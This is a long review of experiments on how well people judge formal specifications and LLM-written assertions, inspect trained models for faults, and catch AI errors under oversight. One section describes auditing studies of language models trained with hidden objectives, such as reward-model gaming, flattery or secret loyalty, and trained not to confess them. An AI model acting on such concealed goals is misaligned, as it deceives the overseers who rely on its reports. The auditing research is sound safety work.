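The students recognised the weakest tool, but their ratings of specifications written by people, SpecSyn and SpecGen did not differ significantly, even though about one in six of SpecGen's statements was incorrect. They gave low marks to Preguss, whose statements were nearly always correct but left out a lot. They may have noticed gaps more readily than errors. The evidence is limited because the test used 14 functions that every tool could handle, and SpecGen may have made fewer mistakes on those. "Correct" here means that a statement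 matches the code, so an accurate description of a fault would count as correct.

SpecSyn has a useful check for weak specifications, which makes small changes to the program and prompts the language model for a stronger specification if too many of the altered versions still satisfy the current one. For the program that should return the larger number, this could expose "the result is one of the inputs", because a version that returned the second number would also pass. It would not expose "the result is the first input", which describes the fault exactly, because that specification rules out the altered version.

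Tagliaferro and colleagues counted 22 percent of their formulas as wrong. If reviewers were as fallible as those in the Bayes' rule example, about 16 percent of the formulas they approved would still be wrong. If a team used the time saved on drafting to produce five times as many formulas, its reviewers would have five times as many to read and would approve about five times as many wrong ones.

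## Experiments on whether people can tell if a specification is right

Language models can draft formulas faster than people can check them, and checking helps only if the reader can recognise a wrong formula. Many researchers have assumed that readers can. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers from the previous decade that claimed formal logic makes automated systems easier for people to interpret. None of the 25 reported testing the claim on anyone except its own authors.

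Doubts about whether people can tell if a specification is right go back to the 1990s. *Formal methods* (Loomes and Vinter, 1996) suggested that people reading formal descriptions make the same kinds of errors as people reasoning in ordinary language. *Evaluating formal specifications* (Vinter, 1998) tested this with Z, a mathematical notation for specifying software. Computer scientists trained in Z often relied on everyday shortcuts instead of logic, especially when a formula referred to familiar things. One shortcut was to treat a rule as relevant because it mentioned the right objects, even when it did not apply. According to Siu and colleagues, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

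### Would the robot always win?

Siu and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, asked 62 people to judge rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red robots, which never moved. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as position.

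For each question, participants saw a starting map and a set of rules, and had to decide whether blue would win under every plan that obeyed the rules. They could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could obey them, or that the rules allowed plans in which blue loses. Everyone answered 30 questions drawn at random from a pool of 60. Some questions gave the rules as a formula, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree. Most participants were volunteers from the general public, but 13 were familiar with formal methods. Participants earned 67 cents for each correct answer on top of a fixed payment, and the best scorers won a bonus.

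On average, participants answered 45 percent of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33 percent. Someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent, because half of the rule sets in the pool were valid.

Participants did much better on valid rules than on rules that allowed blue to lose, which they misjudged more often than not. Suppose, for example, that the only rule is that the blue robot must collect the flag and be home within 30 steps, and a red robot is standing on the shortest route. A reader who finds a way round the red robot has found a plan that obeys the rule and wins. The rule is still invalid, because it also allows the blue robot to run into the red one. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped looking once they had found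 one winning plan, though the experiment did not record how they reasoned. In a safety review, this habit would lead people to approve rules that permit accidents.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text. Unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty, since the English text translated all of them. Participants also did not make significantly more errors on longer or more deeply nested rules, but even the longest rule had only 49 symbols.

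Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (the correlation was 0.28), but scores still varied a lot among the 13 familiar participants. These 13 were also very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Across all 62 participants, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was detectable but too small to help a team decide which specifications needed a second look.

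### Constructing examples before answering

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge rules better if they first have to work with them. The team was from the same laboratory and included Siu. The idea comes from active learning, a teaching method in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. The 55 participants judged ten sets of rules for a similar game, in which the blue player had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player.

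Two of the three groups had to draw example routes before answering. An answer of "valid" required three routes that obeyed the rules and won, while "invalid" required only one that obeyed the rules and lost. One losing route proves that the rules are invalid, but three winning routes don't prove that the remaining routes also win.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing routes | 62% | 20 minutes |
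| Drew routes, with no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, and software rejected any that broke the rules | 67% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy was 65 percent overall, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent without clearly improving their answers. However, each group had only 13 to 15 people after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight who had given up on the task and analysed four others separately. With groups this small and scores this varied, the true effect of drawing routes with feedback could be anything from about 6 points worse to 16 points better, so a very large benefit is unlikely but a useful one is still possible.

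The routes participants drew show two kinds of mistake. Without feedback, 34 percent of the routes broke the rules they were supposed to obey, so many participants had misunderstood the rules or ignored part of them. Other participants understood the rules but still answered wrongly. When the rules were invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that obeyed the rules. These participants had drawn winning routes but had not found a losing route that the rules also allowed.

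One participant had a good way to avoid this. They imagined that the robot was trying to get caught and asked whether the rules would prevent it. They then checked whether the robot could also fail by running out of time.

The rise from 45 percent in the first experiment to 65 percent in the second does not show that people had improved. The second experiment offered only two answers, which raised the expected score from random guessing from 33 percent to 50. The averages were 12 points above random guessing in the first experiment and 15 in the second. In the first experiment, participants who realised that a set of rules was invalid still lost the mark if they chose the wrong reason. The second experiment also used different rules and excluded people who had given up.

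The two experiments gave different results on the bias towards approval. In the second, whether the rules were valid had no significant effect on accuracy. The extra work of drawing routes cannot easily explain this, because the analysis included the group that drew no routes.

### What trained readers misunderstand

People must know what a formula means before they can judge whether it is right. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying this after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

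They tested students on a university logic course and researchers who had used temporal logic before. The formulas were short and described simple things, such as a panel with red, green and blue lights. After a first round to develop the questions, they ran three more:

| Participants | Errors when putting a formula into English | Errors when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
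| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

One formula caught out people in every group:

R → X X X R

R means "the red light is on" and X means "in the next state", so X X X R means "the red light is on three states from now". The formula has no G ("always") at the front, so it says only that if the red light is on in the first state, it is also on three states later. Four of the researchers and four of the 11 students who thought aloud read it as if the G were there, so that whenever the red light is on, it is also on three states later.

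The two readings give different results for the same sequence of lights:

| Red light | Actual meaning | With "always" added |
|---|---|---|
| On, off, off, on, then off for good | Satisfied | Broken |
| Off, on, then off for good | Satisfied | Broken |
| On, then off for good | Broken | Broken |
| On for good | Satisfied | Satisfied |

In the first row, the light is on in the first and fourth states, which is all the formula requires. The added "always" would also require it to be on in the seventh state. In the second row, the light is off at the start, so the formula requires nothing.

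The same mistake would matter for the braking requirement G (c → F≤1 b), which requires the brakes to come on within a second whenever a pedestrian is on a collision course. If an engineer left out the G, which means "always", the formula would cover only the first moment of the drive. A car that started with nobody in front of it would satisfy the formula even if it never braked. A reviewer who mentally supplied the missing "always" would approve the formula.

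"Until" caused even more trouble. The formula "warning U repair" means that the warning stays on until the repair happens, and that the repair eventually happens. About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud overlooked the second part at least once, as did two of the researchers. Someone who reads the formula this way may think it allows a fault that nobody ever repairs, when it rules that out.

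*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, covers temporal logic for sequences that end, such as the run of a program that stops. Students who had been taught the logic described 16 percent of formulas incorrectly. At a research symposium on the logic, 24 attendees and colleagues described 20 percent incorrectly, though time pressure may have contributed. Some beginners read the three-state formula in a third way, taking it to mean that a light that comes on stays on for the next three states.

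A specification usually contains many formulas, so with an error rate of 15 percent per formula, a reader is likely to misunderstand at least one. If the errors are independent, the chance of understanding all of ten formulas is about 20 percent.

A better notation may help people who write specifications. In a controlled experiment with 215 participants, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues found that specifications written with ready-made patterns were more often correct than those written in temporal logic. This supports using restricted English, as tools such as FRET do. The finding is compatible with the Lincoln Laboratory result that format made no difference, because the Lincoln Laboratory participants judged the consequences of finished rules instead of writing new ones.

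### Programmers judging assertions

Many programmers read assertions, though most never read temporal logic. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition while the program runs and reports an error if the condition is false. Assertions are written in the programming language that programmers already use, so they are a good way to test whether people judge specifications better when the notation is familiar.

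Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, recruited 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each judged whether about ten assertions written by language models correctly described the behaviour of short functions. Participants saw each function with a description of its purpose, and they could assume that the function worked.

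They recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, so they approved about half of the assertions they should have rejected. The earlier Bayes' rule example uses these rates. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not their answer was right. If correct and incorrect assertions are equally common, their overall accuracy is about 61 percent, compared with 50 percent for someone who approves everything.

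One of the functions takes a list of numbers and reports whether any two are closer together than a given threshold. A language model's assertion for it amounts to this:

Either the function returned "no", or the list contains two numbers i and j, with i ≠ j, that differ by less than the threshold.

The condition i ≠ j is there to stop the assertion comparing a number with itself. But i and j stand for the values of the numbers, not their positions in the list, so the assertion also ignores two separate numbers that happen to be equal. With a threshold of 0.5, this is what happens:

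| List | Right answer | Function returns | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.3, 9.0 | Yes | Yes | Passes, as it should |
| 2.0, 2.0, 9.0 | Yes | Yes | Reports an error, although the function is right |
| 1.0, 1.3, 9.0 | Yes | No | Passes, although the function is wrong |

In the second row, the two 2.0s are as close as numbers can be, but the assertion skips them. The only other difference between numbers in the list is 7, so the assertion rejects the right answer. In the third row, the assertion accepts the function's "no" without checking the list, so a function that always returned "no" would pass every time.

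Only 18 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was incorrect, while 77 percent of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognised that it was correct. Results for single functions are rough, because only about 15 people judged each version. Some functions showed the opposite pattern. For one that matches brackets, 82 percent recognised that the incorrect assertion was incorrect, and 18 percent recognised that the correct one was correct. The programmers were therefore biased towards approval on average, but the particular assertion can affect their judgement more than this bias does.

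Kaufman and Murali counted an assertion as incorrect only if it could reject a right answer, as in the second row. Running the assertion on enough examples often reveals such a mistake. The third row shows a weaker kind of check that accepts wrong answers, and this can go unnoticed because nothing reports an error. Participants separately rated how completely each assertion described its function. For the correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with an independent measure of how many bugs the assertion would catch.

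### Explanations that raise confidence

Some assertions came with a comment in ordinary English. Before the experiment, Kaufman and Murali registered a prediction that comments would help. They found no overall benefit, even from comments that described the assertion exactly.

Programmers were right 54 percent of the time when a comment left out part of the assertion and 63 percent of the time when there was no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but they were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones. They were also more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99).

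This matters for teams that ask a language model to explain the specifications it writes. An explanation can be true but omit the condition that makes the formula wrong, as "checks that two numbers are close together" would for the assertion above. Someone who reads the explanation first may look for the parts of the formula that match it.

The time people took fits this account. Programmers spent an average of 123 seconds on incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they wrongly approved. For correct assertions, right and wrong answers took nearly the same time. In a follow-up study, ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud. They often looked for a case that would break the assertion, but mostly after something else had made them suspicious. When they relied partly on intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 judgements.

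Kaufman and Murali noticed the difference between correct and incorrect assertions during their early analysis and had not set out to study it, so it needs confirmation from an experiment designed to test it. The effect was large, however, and it agrees with the first Lincoln Laboratory experiment. Siu and colleagues also found signs of it when they reanalysed the first set of data from Greenman and colleagues. Those participants were generally good at telling whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula, but one group of students did not clearly succeed in recognising sequences that did not satisfy it.

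### How far the results apply to professional review

None of these experiments tested people whose job is to review safety-critical specifications. Many of the Lincoln Laboratory participants had never seen temporal logic before and were given only a short tutorial. Vinter's finding about experience suggests that specialists would do better, and the researchers tested by Greenman and colleagues made fewer errors than the students. But the researchers still made many errors, and programming experience did not predict accuracy in the assertion experiment. It is reasonable to expect experienced reviewers to catch more than half of the faults, but these experiments provide no good evidence of how many more.

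The tasks were also much simpler than real ones, which probably makes the results too favourable. A braking specification has more formulas, more exceptions and a messier environment than a grid with stationary opponents. However, the participants had only just learned the game, which biases the results in the other direction. A brake engineer knows how cars behave and may immediately see that a rule would be dangerous. Familiarity does not always help, though, since Vinter's participants reasoned less logically when formulas referred to things they knew.

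A stronger objection is that professional reviewers may spend days on a specification, not two minutes on a question. People who found incorrect assertions had spent longer on them. The ten programmers who thought aloud did better than participants in the main experiment, getting 39 of their 50 judgements right, perhaps because explaining their reasoning made them more careful. But the Lincoln Laboratory participants who drew routes spent twice as long as the others for little or no gain. More time probably helps only if people use it to look for failures.

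Professionals also have tools that the participants lacked. A model checker could have searched every route in the capture-the-flag game and found any losing one, but only because the experimenters had defined winning exactly. Hurley and colleagues used the game as a stand-in for intentions that are hard to write down, such as "complete the task safely". A tool cannot search for violations of an intention that nobody has formalised, though it can show people examples of what a specification allows.

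The agreement between these experiments is informative because they used several notations, from mathematical logic to Python, and participants ranging from members of the public to researchers in formal methods. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) found similar difficulties with regular expressions, which are formulas for matching text. People who tried to pick the right one by reading a short list of candidates succeeded between 22 and 62 percent of the time, depending on the problem.

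The best-supported conclusion is that an exact meaning does not make a formal specification easy to judge. The evidence about confidence is nearly as good, because all three experiments that measured it found people about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The bias towards approval is less certain, since the 2024 experiment did not find it. The results do not establish a detection rate for professional reviewers, who might do considerably better than 49 percent.

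## Experiments on finding faults by inspecting a trained model

Developers never write down most of what a pedestrian detector has learned, so people also look for faults in the trained model itself. They may want to confirm a fault they already suspect, such as a detector that responds to the green field behind a pedestrian, or to discover one that nobody has thought of. Experiments suggest that current methods are better at confirming suspected faults than at discovering new ones.

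### What a person can inspect

Some models are simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a set of curves showing how each input changes the result. Large neural networks are too complex for this, so researchers have developed methods that show part of how a network works.

| What the inspector sees | How it is produced | What it might show for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted input features | Software calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels with the largest effect | The field lights up and the person does not |
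| Concept scores | Somebody collects images of a concept, such as grass. Software finds the internal activity that sets them apart, then measures whether more of it raises the score for "pedestrian" | Grass has a high score |
| Influential training examples | Software estimates how much each training image affected a particular result, and ranks the images | The top images share a background |
| Internal features | A second model splits the network's internal activity into separate features, and a language model labels them | A feature labelled "field" is active |
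| Behaviour on chosen inputs | The inspector changes one thing in the image and runs the detector again | The detector misses the same person on grey tarmac |

Only the last method tests directly whether the field makes a difference. The others provide clues that the inspector has to interpret.

### The model that treated asthma as protection

The best-known success comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set, their area under the curve was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs.

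Another model in the project consisted of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana writes in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that nobody needs a medical background to question this rule. The team asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors considered asthma such a serious risk that they often sent pneumonia patients who had it straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

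The readable model exposed the fault because it showed the link between asthma and death separately, so anyone could compare that link with common sense. Measuring accuracy on test data could not reveal the fault, because the test patients had received the same intensive care and the prediction was right for them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the general problem that test data often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data. To see why the rule was dangerous, the reviewers also had to know how hospitals treat asthma patients and that the model would be making its predictions before that treatment began.

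The team could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but rejected them because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have survived more often because they received extra care. In slides about the case, Caruana (2017) asks what other "bad patterns" the rules had missed.

There probably were some. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, covering 14,199 patients, with a model that gives each input its own curve. The model adds up the scores from the curves and converts the total into a probability of death:

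p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A total of −2.2 means a risk of about 10 percent, and one more point raises it to about 23 percent. Doctors can look at the asthma term on its own and set it to zero without retraining the model. This model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843), and it had learned the asthma pattern too. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project team had not noticed either pattern, even though it had readable models.

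Reading a whole model becomes less practical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than going through all of them. Such a sample could easily miss a harmful term that affects only a few patients.

### Inspectors who were warned and inspectors who were not

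The asthma case does not show how often inspection works. To measure this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in image classifiers. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells such models. Participants saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and heat maps of the pixels that mattered. They then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The study used three kinds of heat map, so there are three median ratings for each model:

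| Model | Median ratings |
|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4, 4 and 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2, 2 and 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1, 2 and 1 |

Most participants noticed that the heat maps for the model that relied on the background did not highlight the part of the picture they expected. Even so, they did not reject this model as firmly as the other faulty models, and some recommended it. They rejected the model with wrong labels mainly because of its predictions. Predictions do not reveal a fault that has not yet caused a visible error, as with a detector tested only on people in green fields.

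In a second study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether a warning helps. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and warned one group that the model might rely on misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
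|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no type of explanation brought the median rating of the faulty model below the midpoint. Heat maps and concept scores lowered it from 4 to 3, so they seem to have raised some doubt. Influential examples lowered the rating of the sound model just as much as that of the faulty one, so they did not help people tell the two apart. With a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected the faulty model.

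The researchers' automated tests help explain this. In one, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all the youngest patients in the training data, so that a network could use the tag to recognise that age group. To check whether it did, they took X-rays that the network had assigned to other groups, added the tag, and counted how many switched to the youngest group. They called a network faulty if more than 85 percent switched and sound if fewer than 10 percent did.

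Heat maps highlighted the tag when it was in the X-ray, but an inspector who looked only at X-rays without a tag would have seen no sign of the fault. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in networks that did not depend on it. Concept scores gave fewer false alarms, but someone has to supply each concept. When the researchers left out the tag, the scores for ordinary medical concepts did not distinguish faulty networks from sound ones. Both methods performed poorly when the misleading cue was a blurred background, even though the researchers knew about the blur.

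### Explanations that contain more than people find in them

An inspector who has been warned of a possible fault still has to read the explanation correctly. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested this with a fault in the training data. For 10 percent of the people earning over $50,000, they replaced the person's age with the average, 38. They asked 80 online workers, 20 for each type of explanation, to judge whether models had learned from data with this fault. Participants practised on 15 examples with feedback and then answered 15 more without it.

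The researchers tested explanations including SHAP and LIME, which both show how much each input mattered to a prediction. SHAP divides the prediction among the inputs according to their estimated contributions. LIME creates small variations of one case and fits a simple formula to the model's predictions for them. The researchers also trained a computer program on the information people saw, to find out how much of the answer that information contained.

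| Information shown | People's accuracy | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 67% | 100% |
| Readable model with a curve for each input | 64% | 100% |
| LIME | 48% | 76% |
| Predictions only | 41% | 67% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent on average. SHAP and the readable model contained all the information needed to detect the fault, but people extracted only part of it. LIME contained less of this information. However, the people were not specialists, and the program had far more practice than they did.

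These participants knew what kind of fault to look for. Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Kaur and colleagues, in which 11 data scientists explored a model with SHAP or readable curves and suggested possible faults themselves. Four mentioned the replaced ages, and three mentioned a second planted fault, inputs that duplicated each other. The sample is small, but the task is closer to that of a safety reviewer who has no list of faults to check.

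### Visible workings and large errors

Showing people how a model works can even distract them from its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some also saw the formula that produced them.

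The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price for a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The exception was an experiment in which participants estimated the price themselves before seeing the model. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers kept people from noticing how odd the apartment was. In the last experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and among them, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

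The researchers had found the weakness by reading the same formula, noticing the weight it gave to bathrooms, and inventing an apartment that would make it fail. Seeing the formula therefore helped them look for a failure, although it hindered people who were busy estimating a price. A safety reviewer's task is more like the researchers', so the experiment is weaker evidence against readable models than it first appears. It is stronger evidence about people who use a model's outputs in their work.

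All these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, and researchers do not appear to have repeated them with current explanation tools. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered misleading in image classifiers. The students knew what they were looking for, so the sessions do not test whether people discover faults unprompted. Much of the newer research studies language models instead, and often uses another language model to inspect them.

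### Searching language models for planted faults

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a "blind auditing game" with teams of people. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and the teams had to find it without being told what it was. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the game briefly. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. Teams identified it with techniques that included examining which internal features were active. This is good evidence that skilled people can discover a fault without knowing what it is, but the teams could assume there was something to find, and the game tested only one model with one objective.

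Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the exercise much larger by replacing the teams with an AI agent. They trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

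With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 36 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It had a helper model write many fragments of text, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format, where it was less likely to hide its behaviour. Tools that read internal activity helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. When those models had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, success rose from 40 to 47 percent. These tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations.

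Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced relevant evidence that the agent did not use. In some cases the agent rarely called the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right guess. The people who saw heat maps highlighting the wrong part of a picture and still recommended the model had a similar difficulty.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

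Researchers plant faults in a model so that they know what an inspection should find. The results apply to real faults only if the planted faults are about as hard to find, and two lines of work from 2026 cast doubt on that.

Szablewski and colleagues planted the same harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models by several training methods. They adjusted the training so that each habit showed up about equally often whichever method they used. An investigating model then tried to identify the habit with the help of an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It succeeded 41 percent of the time with models that had learned the habit directly, and 16 percent of the time with models that had learned it by imitating those models' outputs. Since the behaviour was nearly the same, much of the difference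 must come from how the models acquired it.

The best results also came from comparing the altered model with the original, but developers of a real system often have no fault-free version to compare it with. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, likewise found that the training method affects what inspection recovers. Their set of models included some with planted demographic biases in clinical reasoning.

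In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested inspection tools on faults that nobody had planted. Their system collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, the model Gemma described code that adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9. The possible results are 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, so the misleading names were evidently the main cause.

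The researchers then had another language model predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. They gave it the conversation, either alone or with one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity. None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for both target models and for predictors from three companies. For Gemma, across 1,294 test questions and a range of settings, the tools changed the area under the curve by between −0.012 and +0.004.

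Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A planted habit often shows up as a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation, so an inspector can look for whatever does not belong. The cause of a natural fault is usually something in the conversation itself, like the word "max". The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but for the one tool checked for this, they stated the causal link in only 0.6 percent of the cases where there was one.

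This is strong evidence against relying on success with planted faults, but it does not show that the tools are useless for natural ones. The researchers kept only behaviours with a clear cause that an edit could isolate, and did not let the predictor alter the model's internal activity. The tools may be more useful when no edit can isolate the cause, for example when a model may have behaved well because it recognised a test. The inspectors were also language models, and skilled people might use the same clues better.

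### Getting a suspicion and testing it

People often defend imperfect inspection tools as a source of ideas for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which such a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave older language models only a description of the behaviour and asked for possible causes. In each case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. Ideas about the cause may therefore be easier to find than good tests of them, at least once somebody has noticed the behaviour.

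The automated search can miss rare faults because it considers only behaviour that appears in at least 30 percent of responses to a prompt. A pedestrian detector that failed once in a thousand encounters would be dangerous, but a search with that threshold would not find the fault unless it happened to try the conditions that cause it. The search's developers also had to revise the instructions many times before it stopped picking out uninteresting cases.

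How well a team can search for faults it does not already suspect also depends on the model's inputs. The pneumonia data described each patient with 46 inputs that doctors understand. A team could have changed each input in turn, recorded how the neural network's prediction changed, and shown doctors the results. That would probably have exposed the asthma fault without a readable model. An image has no comparable list of meaningful inputs, so someone has to think of a feature such as the hospital tag, the grass or the blur before testing for it.

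## Experiments on catching an AI system's wrong outputs

If inspection misses a fault in a model, the fault is still there when the model goes into use. The main defence is then often a person who checks the outputs and overrides the wrong ones. In many safety arguments, this person counts as a barrier, a separate layer of protection that must also fail before anyone is harmed. Participants in the SMIRK workshop, for example, counted on the driver to brake.

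A barrier can greatly reduce the calculated risk. Suppose a braking system misses the pedestrian in one of every 1,000 dangerous encounters, and the driver brakes in time in nine out of ten of those cases. Only one encounter in 10,000 then ends in a collision. Without the driver, the software would have to be ten times better to match that. But the nine-in-ten rate has to hold for the encounters in which the software fails. The driver and the camera may both fail to see a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, and drivers may come to rely on the system. If drivers brake in time in only four out of ten of these cases, six encounters in 10,000 end in a collision.

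Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe several ways human oversight can act as a safety layer. The person may take over when the system reaches its limits, or detect and override individual errors. Most ambitiously, the person and the system may do better together than either alone. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before using them. The US health research agency AHRQ cautions that this relies on consistent review, which people do not always provide. Investigators have also examined deaths in which an overseer failed to intervene, but experiments better measure how often people catch errors.

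### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

The article requires developers to enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override an output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

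None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published the amending law that postponed it, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

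The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify what share of an AI system's errors human overseers must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the context of its use cause automation bias.

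Teaching reviewers about AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Researchers gave half the groups unaltered suggestions from a language model and the other half suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. Physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

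### Why people miss errors

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output or to overlook something because the system did not mention it. Most experiments measure the first kind of error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people changed their identification of something to follow incorrect AI advice. The rate was 9.0 percent among members of the public and 3.9 percent among cadets at West Point, the US military academy.

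In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they followed the advice across an important threshold 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7 percent of the 560. Time pressure did not change how often the harmful switches happened, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 560 assessments include those with good advice, so the 7 percent does not measure how often the experts missed the AI's errors.

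The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

A second problem is that vigilance falls over time. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second. Watching a dial is duller than most work with AI, but an AI system is usually right, which gives its users another reason to relax. One of the 12 regular users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

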